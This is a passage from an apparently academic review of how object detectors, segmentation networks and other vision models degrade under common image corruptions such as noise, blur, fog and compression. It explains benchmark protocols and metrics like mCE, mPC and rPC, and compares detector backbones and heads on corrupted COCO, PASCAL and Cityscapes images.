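# Robustness of Object Detection, Segmentation, Optical Flow, Saliency and Visual Odometry to Image Corruptions

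## The tasks, the corruptions and the scores

An image corruption is a change that lowers an image's quality, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, and that is not designed to fool a particular model. Corruptions are common outside the laboratory. Sensors add grain at dusk, fast turns blur the frame, and encoders discard detail to send images over a slow radio link. People can usually still interpret such images, but computer vision models often make mistakes on them. To measure the effect, researchers corrupt test images and compare a model's results with its clean performance, which is its score on the unaltered images.

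Most research on robustness to image corruptions concerns classification, in which a model assigns one label to a whole picture. The software in cars, drones and robots also has to locate objects, outline surfaces, follow motion and work out where the camera is, and each of these tasks can fail in ways that classification cannot.

### One street scene, five outputs

Suppose a camera behind a windscreen films a crossing. A bus waits on the left, a woman pushes a bicycle across the road about forty metres ahead, and parked cars line the right kerb.

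An object detector returns a list of rectangles, each with a class and a confidence, such as "bus, 0.98". A semantic segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel but does not separate individual objects, so adjacent parked cars merge into one "car" region. Instance segmentation, which is closely related to detection, does separate them. An optical flow model takes two successive frames and returns an arrow for every pixel, showing how far and in which direction the surface at that point has moved in the image. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) defines flow as the true three-dimensional motion of visible surfaces, projected onto the image plane; other researchers define it as apparent motion.

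A saliency model returns a map that estimates where people would look. Here the woman would probably be the brightest part of the map. Visual odometry uses the whole video and returns the camera's path, with a position and an orientation for each moment. SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) also maps the surroundings and corrects past errors, for instance when the car returns to a street it has already passed.

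Networks for detection and segmentation usually have two parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone turns the image into features, which are grids of numbers that encode edges, textures and shapes. Engineers usually train it first on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs for classification. The head turns the features into boxes or pixel labels. The same backbone can work with many different heads, so a detector and a classifier may share most of their network.

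### The ImageNet-C protocol

The standard method for measuring robustness to corruptions comes from classification. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 artificial corruptions, each at five severities, to the ImageNet validation set. The resulting 75 altered versions of the set make up ImageNet-C.

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
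|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light; the discrete nature of light; bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus; a frosted pane; a fast-moving camera; a camera rushing towards an object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation; ice crystals on the lens or window; fog; changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transform, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting and object colour; stretching of small regions; enlargement of a low-resolution image; lossy compression |

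The corruption algorithms vary their output slightly even at a fixed severity, so no two images get the same fog. This fog is a random cloud texture that does not depend on distance. Later work added geometry-aware corruptions, which use the scene's depth so that fog thickens towards the horizon.

Developers may train on ImageNet and any other data, but they should not train on the 15 test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a model handles corruptions it has not seen. For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four further corruptions, one for each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

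Their score compares a classifier $f$ with AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions. The division by AlexNet's errors keeps hard corruptions such as fog from outweighing easy ones such as brightness. A second score, relative mCE, first subtracts each network's clean error from its corrupted error, and so compares how much the two networks lose.

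mCE and relative mCE can lead to different conclusions about robustness. ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet, and an mCE of 76.7%, so it made roughly three quarters as many mistakes as AlexNet on corrupted images. But its relative mCE was 105%, meaning that corruption raised its error slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the apparent gain in robustness was a gain in accuracy.

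An adversarial perturbation, unlike a common corruption, is a small change that an attacker computes to make one particular model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a model's average accuracy over common corruptions, $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}[P(f(c(x))=y)]$, and adversarial robustness as its lowest accuracy over all perturbations within a small budget, $\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}P(f(x+\delta)=y)$.

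*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) extended the protocol to detection. It adapted the 15 corruptions to images of any size and applied them to PASCAL VOC and COCO, which contain everyday photographs, and to Cityscapes, which contains street scenes. It kept the five severities, the four corruptions for tuning and the ban on training with the test corruptions.

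That ban has become hard to follow. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a huge collection of web images, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found photographs with the same defects. In the feature space of a trained network, ImageNet-C was a distance of about 40 from LAION, while their own set of six deliberately bizarre distortions was about 70 away. Recent classifiers have similar scores near the top on ImageNet-C, but their scores vary widely on the new set. So when a model with a web-trained backbone does well on the old corruptions, it may generalise well or it may have been trained on similar images. The difference doesn't matter to a buyer who only wants a camera system to work in fog, but it does to anyone who wants to predict how the system will handle an unfamiliar defect.

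The severity scale is also a problem, because the same level can mean different amounts of distortion for different corruptions. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far each ImageNet-C-style corruption alters COCO images, using peak signal-to-noise ratio among other measures. A lower ratio means a stronger change. At severity 3, the ratio was 26.7 dB for JPEG compression, 22.2 dB for defocus blur and 15.8 dB for Gaussian noise. Elastic transform even altered images less at severity 3 (18.7 dB) than at severity 2 (12.8 dB). Becker and colleagues warn that these figures describe the size of the distortion and do not predict how hard a task becomes.

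Elastic transform causes another problem outside classification because it shifts parts of the image but not the ground-truth boxes. A detector that correctly locates a displaced object can therefore score lower, so the score reflects both real detection failures and misplaced ground-truth boxes.

### Scores for boxes and pixels

Detection scores start from the overlap between a predicted box $B_p$ and a true box $B_t$. The intersection over union is the area that the boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together:

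$$IoU = \frac{|B_p \cap B_t|}{|B_p \cup B_t|}$$

It runs from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for a perfect fit.

Average precision (AP) builds on IoU. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes how to compute it for one class of object. The evaluator matches each predicted box to the true object it overlaps most, provided their IoU exceeds a threshold, which is 0.5 in PASCAL VOC. The evaluator then goes through the boxes from most to least confident, and after each one computes precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). To smooth out dips, it replaces each precision with the highest precision found at that recall or any higher one. AP is the area under the resulting curve, and the final score is the mean AP over classes.

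For example, a detector might predict five boxes for a scene with four pedestrians. From most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75. The detector misses the fourth pedestrian, so AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. If fog makes the detector most confident about its first wrong box, the order becomes wrong, right, right, right, wrong, and AP drops to about 0.56 even though the five boxes are the same.

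Datasets differ in the details. The older PASCAL VOC rule, which *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) gives as a formula, samples the smoothed precision at 11 levels of recall:

$$AP = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{r\in\{0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,1\}} p_{\text{interp}}(r)$$

COCO uses 101 recall levels, and its main score is stricter about position. According to *The Big Data Myth* (2023), the evaluator computes AP at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results. Papers write AP50 for AP at the 0.5 threshold alone, and many use mAP and AP interchangeably.

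*Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) points out that AP depends on the order of the confidences and gives no guidance on where to set the cut-off that a detector needs in use. This limitation matters for corrupted images. If fog halved every confidence across a test set, AP would not change, but a system that discards every box below 0.8 would return nothing.

For segmentation, the evaluator counts pixels. For one class, with $TP$ pixels correctly given that class, $FP$ wrongly given it and $FN$ missed,

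$$IoU = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

over the whole test set, and mIoU is the mean over classes. Cityscapes, which Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) introduced in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, has 19 of them. Its makers deliberately recorded no heavy rain or snow, which makes it a convenient clean starting point for artificial corruptions.

Cordts and colleagues also noted that IoU favours objects that cover much of the image. They halved the resolution of the true labels, scaled them back up and scored the result as a prediction. The ordinary IoU hardly changed, while a version that gives small objects more weight fell clearly. A corruption that erases distant pedestrians but leaves the road intact could therefore lower mIoU only slightly.

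### Scores for motion

Optical flow has an error score, so lower is better. The end-point error is the average distance in pixels between two motion fields $u$ and $v$, usually the predicted and the true one, over the set of pixels $\Omega$:

$$EPE(u,v) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\|u_i - v_i\|$$

A few vectors with very large errors can dominate this average, so benchmarks also report the share of pixels that are off by more than one pixel. Oei and colleagues apply the same formula to a model's outputs on clean and corrupted images to measure prediction stability. Stability is high whenever the two outputs are similar, even if both are wrong.

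A camera path needs two scores. Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Failure or Drift?*, first align the estimated path with the true one by shifting, turning and rescaling it, because a single camera cannot tell a small near scene from a large distant one. Write $T_i$ for the true pose (position and orientation) at moment $i$, $\hat T_i$ for the estimate, $S$ for the alignment and "trans" for the position part of a pose. The absolute pose error over $N$ poses is

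$$APE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|\text{trans}\left(T_i^{-1}S\hat T_i\right)\right\|^2}$$

and the relative pose error compares movements over a short interval $\Delta$. If $D_i = T_i^{-1}T_{i+\Delta}$ is the true movement that starts at moment $i$, and $\hat D_i$ is the estimated movement, worked out in the same way from the estimated poses, then over $M$ such intervals

$$RPE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left\|\text{trans}\left(D_i^{-1}\hat D_i\right)\right\|^2}$$

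If a system misjudges one bend by a single degree and makes no other mistake, its estimated position will be almost nine metres off 500 metres down the road, before any alignment. APE includes this growing error at every later pose, while RPE is affected only over the short stretch around the bend. Neither score can be computed for a system that loses track and returns no path, so Thomas and colleagues count lost tracking separately from drift.

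Saliency research has its own family of scores, which compare the predicted map with recorded eye movements.

### Scores under corruption

A model tested on 15 corruptions at five severities has 75 results. Michaelis and colleagues condensed them into the mean performance under corruption,

$$mPC = \frac{1}{N_c N_s}\sum_{c,\,s} P_{c,s}$$

where $P_{c,s}$ is the ordinary task score on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, with $N_c = 15$ and $N_s = 5$. Dividing by the clean performance gives the relative performance under corruption, $rPC = mPC / P_{\text{clean}}$. Unlike mCE, neither involves a reference model.

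Two invented detectors show how the scores can diverge from one another. The example uses only four corruptions, all at severity 3, to keep the arithmetic short. The entries are AP in per cent.

| | Clean | Noise | Blur | Fog | JPEG | mPC | rPC | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 22 | 32 | 25 | 41 | 30 | 60% | 22 |
| Model B | 36 | 26 | 24 | 27 | 31 | 27 | 75% | 24 |

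Model A has the higher mPC. It is the better choice for a camera that will meet these four corruptions about equally often, because it scores higher on average across them. Model B has the higher rPC because it keeps three quarters of its clean performance, while A keeps three fifths. rPC is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a design resists corruption better, apart from being better in general. It is a poor basis for choosing a detector, since one that scored 10 on every image, clean or corrupted, would have an rPC of 100%. Michaelis and colleagues rank models by mPC and ask researchers to report clean performance, mPC and rPC.

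The last column gives the worst-case score, which is the lowest mIoU or AP across all corruptions at a fixed severity. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a pair of large benchmarks for segmentation and detection, uses it as its main summary. B again scores higher, with a minimum of 24 under blur compared with A's 22 under noise. The score is useful to someone who cannot control which corruptions occur and wants to know how poorly a model might perform. But it reflects only one corruption, and adding corruptions to the list can lower the score but never raise it, so worst-case scores from different lists are not comparable.

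mPC weights its 15 corruptions equally, so frosted glass counts as much as fog or snow, and rain, which is not among the 15, does not count at all. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness instead weights each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the world. Because their weather differs, fleet operators in Norway and Singapore could reasonably want different averages of the same 75 numbers.

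### Why these tasks may react differently

If blur leaves a bus recognisable, a classifier can still correctly label it "bus". A detector also has to locate the bus's edges, and the same error in pixels matters more for small objects. If an otherwise perfect box is four pixels too far to one side, the IoU is 0.96 for a bus 200 pixels wide, which is above all ten COCO thresholds. For a distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide, it is 0.67, which is above only four of them.

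Results from Michaelis and colleagues loosely fit this arithmetic. Faster R-CNN, a common detector, kept about 60% of its clean performance on corrupted PASCAL VOC images and 33% on corrupted Cityscapes images, which contain many small objects. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since the study used the lenient AP50 for PASCAL VOC and the strict COCO score for Cityscapes. COCO is a fairer comparison with Cityscapes because it uses the same strict score, and the detector kept 50% of its clean performance there.

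Optical flow depends on finding the same point in two frames. Noise that differs between the frames changes how the point looks in each. Frost on the lens stays still while the street moves behind it, so a model that matches the frost will estimate no motion. Corrupting each video frame independently can also create flicker that no camera would record. For these reasons, Oei and colleagues made 16 of their 20 corruptions consistent over time, between the two cameras of a stereo pair, or with the depth of the scene.

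In odometry and SLAM, each estimate builds on earlier ones. Thomas and colleagues point out that one bad match can alter later poses, the optimisation and the map, so a few ruined frames may do more harm than many slightly noisy ones. In some cases, they found that the error fell as the corruption became more severe. Saliency poses a different problem because the correct answer comes from human viewers, who may look elsewhere once an image is blurred or dark.

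Segmentation models and detectors often start from the backbones of classifiers, so they may share some of the classifiers' weaknesses. Michaelis and colleagues argue that a better head cannot recover information that the backbone has lost. Where this loss causes the failure, a classifier with the same backbone should struggle with the same corruptions. However, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* gives differences in architecture and training objective as reasons why findings from classifiers might not transfer to segmentation.

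## Object detectors on artificially corrupted images

Most work on detectors and image corruptions builds on Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C, three benchmarks that Michaelis and colleagues published in 2019 along with code that can corrupt any collection of images. Later studies have tested newer detectors and added corruptions, but the original 15 remain the common core.

### Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C

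The ImageNet-C code did not work on detection datasets because it required fixed image sizes, and many of its corruptions required square colour images. Michaelis and colleagues rewrote it to accept images of any shape and greyscale images, which make up 2–3% of PASCAL VOC and COCO. The frost corruption, for example, overlays crops from photographs of frost, so they enlarged those photographs whenever a test image was bigger. They then applied every corruption at every severity to the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set and the COCO and Cityscapes validation sets, producing 375,000 corrupted images from COCO's 5,000 validation images.

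The main baseline was Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. This two-stage detector first proposes regions that probably contain an object, then gives each region a class and adjusts its edges.

| Benchmark | Score | Clean performance | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-C | AP50 | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| COCO-C | AP | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Cityscapes-C | AP | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |

The detector did equally well on clean images from COCO and Cityscapes, but its score on corrupted Cityscapes street scenes was a third lower than on corrupted COCO images. Mask R-CNN, a closely related model that also outlines each object, had an even lower rPC on Cityscapes (31.1%).

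Michaelis and colleagues link the large performance drop on Cityscapes to its many small objects. This is plausible because an error of a few pixels lowers IoU more for a small box, and small objects have less detail to lose. But they did not report AP by object size, and the datasets differ in other ways, including size. Cityscapes has 2,975 training images and COCO has about 115,000, a difference that alone could have made the Cityscapes detector more fragile.

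A better test would compare small and large objects within one dataset. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports AP separately for small, medium and large COCO objects. Under an artificial fog and a low-light corruption, the three scores ranked detectors in much the same order. The similar rankings don't show whether small objects lose a larger share of their clean AP than large ones do.

Corruption hurt instance segmentation about as much as detection. On COCO-C, Mask R-CNN kept 50.1% of its clean performance for boxes and 49.1% for segmentation masks. Both outputs come from the same features, so one would expect similar losses if most of the damage occurs in the backbone.

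### Stronger backbones and stronger heads

Michaelis and colleagues compared models that differ mainly in the backbone with models that differ mainly in the head to see which part of a detector matters more. ResNet-101 is a deeper version of ResNet-50. ResNeXt-101 is a stronger design with the same depth as ResNet-101, and the comparison includes a smaller (32x4d) and a larger (64x4d) version. Deformable convolutions are filters that adapt to the image. Among the heads, Cascade R-CNN refines its boxes in several steps, while RetinaNet skips the proposal stage and predicts boxes directly. The points-lost column shows clean performance minus mPC.

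| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | Points lost | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, 32x4d | 40.1 | 22.3 | 17.8 | 55.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, 64x4d | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50, deformable | 40.0 | 22.4 | 17.6 | 56.1% |
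| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 50.1% |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 50.1% |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 49.7% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2% |

Better backbones raised rPC from 50.2% to 56.6%, while better heads left it near 50%. The difference is clearest among three detectors with a clean AP of about 40. Cascade R-CNN, which reached that score through a better head, had an mPC of 20.1. Faster R-CNN, which reached it through a better backbone, had an mPC of 22.3 with the smaller ResNeXt-101 and 22.4 with deformable convolutions. At similar clean performance, mPC was therefore about two points higher with a better backbone than with a better head.

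The points lost show where the higher rPC comes from. Every version of Faster R-CNN in the table lost about 18 points, however good it was on clean images. If a detector with clean performance $P$ always loses a fixed number of points $k$, then

$$rPC = \frac{P-k}{P} = 1-\frac{k}{P}$$

and rPC rises with $P$ automatically. With $k = 18$, the formula gives 50.4% for the weakest backbone and 56.4% for the strongest, almost exactly the measured values. Michaelis and colleagues observed this fixed penalty for every type of corruption except blur.

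A stronger backbone therefore makes a detector more robust as measured by rPC, but it makes almost no difference to the number of points lost under corruption, a measure close to relative mCE for classifiers. Users still benefit, because a better backbone raises scores on corrupted images by about as much as on clean ones. Only about half of the gain from a better head carries over. With the same backbone, Cascade R-CNN beat Faster R-CNN by 4.1 points on clean images and by 1.9 on corrupted ones.

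This pattern fits the argument that corruption destroys information in the backbone, before the head can use it. A cascade can tighten the box around a visible bus, but it can do little if the features no longer contain the bus. The results don't prove this. COCO's score rewards tight boxes, and corruption may only blur the edges that a cascade relies on, leaving the object in the features but not its exact outline.

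The study also varied the heads almost entirely on ResNet-50. Its best detector, Hybrid Task Cascade with a ResNeXt-101 backbone, reached a clean AP of 50.6, an mPC of 32.7 and an rPC of 64.7%. It combined a strong backbone with a better head and additional training data, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Pixel change as a guide to damage

Michaelis and colleagues tested on Pascal-C whether the corruptions that alter an image most also harm detection most. They used two measures of how much an image changed. Root-mean-square error is the typical difference between the pixel values of the clean and corrupted images. Structural similarity compares local patterns and is higher when the two images look more alike.

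Neither structural similarity nor pixel error predicted Faster R-CNN's losses well. The correlation between rPC and structural similarity was 0.48, so the detector did somewhat better on images that still resembled the original. The correlation between rPC and pixel error was 0.45, so larger pixel changes went with smaller losses. If each of the 15 corruptions supplies one data point, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so both results are weak evidence of even a loose relationship.

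Fog and impulse noise illustrate the mismatch. Fog changes nearly every pixel, but smoothly enough to leave local structure intact. The sharp specks that impulse noise scatters over the image break up the fine patterns from which a network builds its features, even though they change only a few pixels.

*VLOD-TTA* (Belal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) shows the same thing in more detail, with results for each Pascal-C corruption. It tests YOLO-World, a detector that takes the names of the wanted objects as text. The table lists YOLO-World's AP50 beside the peak signal-to-noise ratios that Becker and colleagues measured on COCO images at severity 3, where a lower ratio means a larger pixel change.

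| Corruption | Signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | YOLO-World AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 12.9 | 73.6 |
| Fog | 12.3 | 70.4 |
| Frost | 9.7 | 50.6 |
| Snow | 11.2 | 46.4 |
| Elastic transform | 18.7 | 42.0 |
| Contrast | 14.4 | 41.3 |
| Defocus blur | 22.2 | 32.4 |
| Zoom blur | 17.8 | 30.1 |
| Motion blur | 20.2 | 26.9 |
| JPEG | 26.7 | 26.1 |
| Shot noise | 15.6 | 17.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 15.8 | 16.9 |
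| Impulse noise | 15.2 | 16.2 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 20.9 | 11.3 |
| Pixelation | 24.5 | 8.9 |

Pixelation harmed detection the most, although it changed the pixel values less than any corruption except JPEG. Fog did almost the least harm, even though only frost and snow changed the pixel values more. The correlation between the two columns is about −0.6, so larger pixel changes again went with better detection. The columns come from different images and may not refer to the same severities, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between fog and pixelation.

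Measuring how much a camera's image has changed overall is therefore not a reliable way to predict detection failures. A monitor that did this would raise an alarm in light fog and might miss a faulty encoder that ruins detection.

### Sixty-one detectors and 23 corruptions

DetecBench, the detection half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, is much broader than the 2019 study. It compares 61 detectors on COCO, from Faster R-CNN to models from 2024, all at severity 3. It uses the usual 15 corruptions and eight from a newer set called 3D Common Corruptions: near focus, far focus, 3D fog, low light, sensor noise, colour quantisation and two forms of motion blur. Several of these use the scene's geometry. One motion blur simulates a camera moving sideways or up and down, and the other simulates a camera moving towards the scene. The corruption code uses estimated depth when an image has no measured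 depth.

Across these detectors, performance on clean images correlated strongly with performance on corrupted ones, so clean scores are a fair guide to which detectors will do best under corruption. On most corruptions, the scores were reasonable but well below clean performance. On the two 3D motion blurs and 3D fog, however, the detectors failed almost completely, including strong recent ones such as Co-DETR.

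The choice of backbone also mattered here. DINO and DDQ-DETR are recent detectors that search for objects using attention, a mechanism for relating distant parts of an image. With a ResNet-50 backbone, they did reasonably well on clean images but very badly in the worst case. They were among the better detectors in both conditions when they used Swin-L, a large transformer backbone that also uses attention. This agrees with the 2019 comparison of backbones and heads, but Swin-L is much larger than ResNet-50, so these results don't separate the effect of size from that of design.

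*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found only a moderate correlation between a detector's number of parameters and its scores, weaker than work on classifiers had suggested. Transformer backbones generally did better than convolutional ones under corruption, but ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional backbone, did about as well. Detectors that use attention to search for objects scored highest on clean images, but they had no clear advantage under corruption unless they also used a large Swin backbone.

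The near-total failures strongly affect the benchmark's headline score because that score is a minimum. Suppose detector A has an AP of 30 on 20 of the 23 corruptions, detector B has an AP of 20 on the same 20, and both have an AP of 2 on the two 3D motion blurs and 3D fog. A averages 26.3 and B averages 17.7, but both have a worst-case score of 2. If A scored 1.9 on a single blur, it would rank below B despite being clearly better on 20 corruptions.

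*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* justifies including these corruptions by saying they are very realistic, and reports that its findings also hold for average scores. The averages matter for the correlation with clean performance because worst-case scores near zero leave little room for detectors to differ, so a correlation based on those scores alone would be unreliable.

The severity scale may also explain the failures. Becker and colleagues found that level 3 can be barely measurable in one implementation of a corruption and severe in another. Detectors may therefore fail on the 3D blurs because depth-dependent blur is especially harmful, or because level 3 is very strong in this set. Matching the 2D and 3D blurs by measured distortion would help separate the two explanations.

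The 3D corruptions changed the ranking of detectors very little. A detector's average over the 2D corruptions correlated strongly with its average over the 3D ones. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* concludes that researchers who only want to compare detectors can skip the 3D set, which takes much longer to compute. That advice doesn't suit someone who needs to know whether a detector will work at all on a fast-moving vehicle, because the 2D average doesn't show the collapse.

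### Other ways to spoil an image

The 15 original corruptions cover only a few of the ways an image can degrade before it reaches a detector. Becker and colleagues tested YOLOv10-m, a fast one-stage detector from 2024, on 59 corruptions at five severities each. Nineteen follow ImageNet-C, including the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich reserved for tuning. Another 24 come from research on perceived image quality, and 16 simulate faults in real cameras and their supporting electronics.

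At the same nominal severity, ImageNet-C-style corruptions generally lowered AP more than those from image-quality research. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the different purposes of the two collections. Robustness researchers designed the ImageNet-C corruptions as stress tests, while image-quality researchers chose steps that human viewers can tell apart, which may leave objects largely intact. Even "Gaussian blur" has different scales in the two collections, so a detector's score at "blur, severity 3" is hard to interpret unless the software is also named.

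The camera and system faults behaved differently from both other groups, and some caused abrupt failures that the standard corruptions do not reproduce well. Becker and colleagues therefore propose classifying corruptions by where they arise as well as by how they look. They distinguish the environment, the sensor and optics, the camera's image processing, and the later transfer of the data. Defocus, motion and over-smoothing by a camera's software can all look like blur, but they vary across the image in different ways, and a detector that works on one may fail on another.

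### Detectors prompted with text

The detectors that Michaelis and colleagues tested can detect only the object classes in their training data. YOLO-World and Grounding DINO instead accept any list of category names. Both were trained on large collections of images and text to match image regions with words, so a user can apply them to a new dataset without further training.

The detector first produces many candidate boxes, about 8,400 in YOLO-World and 900 in Grounding DINO. It turns the contents of box $i$ into a list of numbers $v_i$, and a text encoder turns category name $k$ into another list $t_k$ of the same length. The score for the pair is their cosine similarity,

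$$s_{i,k} = \frac{v_i^\top t_k}{\|v_i\|\,\|t_k\|}$$

which is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. The detector then discards boxes with low scores and removes duplicates. Corruption can interfere here even if the box is in the right place, because it changes $v_i$ while $t_k$ stays the same.

Belal and colleagues measured Grounding DINO and YOLO-World as baselines for a test-time adaptation method. Without adaptation, the small version of Grounding DINO averaged 20.6 AP on COCO-C, scoring 34.7 on the weather corruptions, 23.0 on the digital ones and 11.2 on blur. YOLO-World's 15 results on Pascal-C average 34.0 AP50, less than half its score under the brightness corruption alone.

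If the COCO-C average covers all five severities, Grounding DINO did about as well as the 2019 Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone, which had an mPC of 20.9. That is respectable for a detector used without training on COCO, but it is not a large gain in robustness. Its large-scale training data may also have included blurred, noisy and compressed photographs, as Li and colleagues found for one web collection. If so, this exposure did not keep it from doing badly on blur.

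These results are for small versions of the two detectors, and larger ones may cope better. On watercolour paintings, which Belal and colleagues used to test unfamiliar styles, the large versions scored more than seven AP50 points higher than the small ones. But size does not remove the weakness altogether. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* lists MM Grounding DINO, a related text-prompted detector with a Swin-L backbone, among the detectors that break down in the worst case despite high scores on clean images.

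### Missed, misplaced and mislabelled objects

AP combines several kinds of mistake that have different consequences. A detector may miss a cyclist, draw the box too far to one side, or label her a pedestrian. At a strict IoU threshold, a misplaced box counts as both a false detection and a missed object, just as a mislabelled one does. A driving system could still brake for a cyclist whose box is slightly shifted or mislabelled, but it cannot react to her if the detector returns no box.

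Comparing AP at different IoU thresholds roughly separates imprecise boxes from missed or mislabelled objects. If corruption lowers the score at an IoU of 0.75 but hardly changes it at 0.5, the detector still finds the objects but places the boxes less precisely. If both scores fall together, missed or mislabelled objects are the more likely cause. Elastic transform makes this test less reliable because it leaves the ground-truth boxes misplaced.

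*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* shows the output of Deformable DETR, another attention-based detector, on one COCO scene. Under zoom blur and 3D fog, the detector missed most of the objects and misplaced boxes. When the same scene was adversarially perturbed, it reported objects that did not exist. One image cannot show how common each failure is, but the contrast suggests that a defence against invented objects would do little to help a detector in fog.

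A detector can locate an object but fail to report it because its confidence is too low. In an example that Belal and colleagues use to motivate their method, YOLO-World or a similar detector placed 167 overlapping boxes on a person, but the highest confidence among them was only 0.14. A separate cluster of 45 boxes wrongly indicated a dog, with a top confidence of 0.15. Both scores were below the cut-off, so the final output was empty. Any cut-off low enough to keep the person would also have kept the dog.

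## Segmentation models on artificially corrupted images

In object detectors, a better backbone improved scores about as much on corrupted images as on clean ones, but only about half of the gain from a better head carried over to corrupted images. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Kamann and Rother (2019) examined a segmentation network in finer detail. They removed or replaced one part at a time, retrained the network on clean images after each change, and tested every version on corrupted ones.

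### Nineteen corruptions

Kamann and Rother corrupted the validation images of Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC 2012 and ADE20K (a large, varied scene dataset with 150 classes) to produce almost 400,000 test images. Sixteen of their 19 corruptions came from ImageNet-C, including the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich had reserved for tuning. The other three imitate real camera faults more closely: noise that is stronger in dark areas, lens blur that grows towards the edges of the image, and barrel distortion, which makes straight lines bulge outwards. Kamann and Rother applied the barrel distortion to the labels as well as the images, avoiding the misaligned labels that make results for elastic transform hard to interpret.

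Their main network, DeepLabv3+ with an Xception-71 backbone, had an mIoU of 78.6% on clean Cityscapes images. The simulated lens blur lowered it to 76.4%, ordinary defocus blur to 60.9%, fog to 64.1% and snow to 18.8%. Kamann and Rother observe that corruptions that destroy fine texture, such as noise, snow, frost and JPEG compression, often do more harm than those that preserve some of it, such as blur and changes in brightness.

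The noise results are averages over only the three mildest severities, because noise was so damaging. The table lists these averages for Xception-71 alongside the average signal-to-noise ratio at the same severities, where a lower ratio means stronger noise.

| Noise | Signal-to-noise ratio | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger in dark areas | 17.8 | 50.2 |
| Speckle | 13.8 | 41.2 |
| Shot | 10.7 | 19.4 |
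| Gaussian | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| Impulse | 8.6 | 10.8 |

The camera-like noise appears far less harmful than Gaussian noise, but it was also weaker at the same nominal severity. Among the noise corruptions, stronger noise always did more damage, even though pixel change poorly predicted which kind of corruption would hurt a detector most.

The same setting also varies in strength between datasets. At severity 1, Gaussian noise left a ratio of 13.2 on Cityscapes and 18.6 on PASCAL VOC, perhaps because the Cityscapes images are darker. The higher ratio probably explains part of why noise did less harm on PASCAL VOC. The lower ratio on Cityscapes may also have contributed to the detectors' larger losses on Cityscapes-C.

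### Robustness and clean performance

To compare models, Kamann and Rother adapted mCE and relative mCE. They replaced the error rate with the degradation $D = 1 - mIoU$ and AlexNet with a segmentation model. Corruption degradation (CD) is the counterpart of mCE, and relative corruption degradation (rCD) is the counterpart of relative mCE:

$$rCD^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s}\left(D^f_{s,c} - D^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s}\left(D^{\text{ref}}_{s,c} - D^{\text{ref}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

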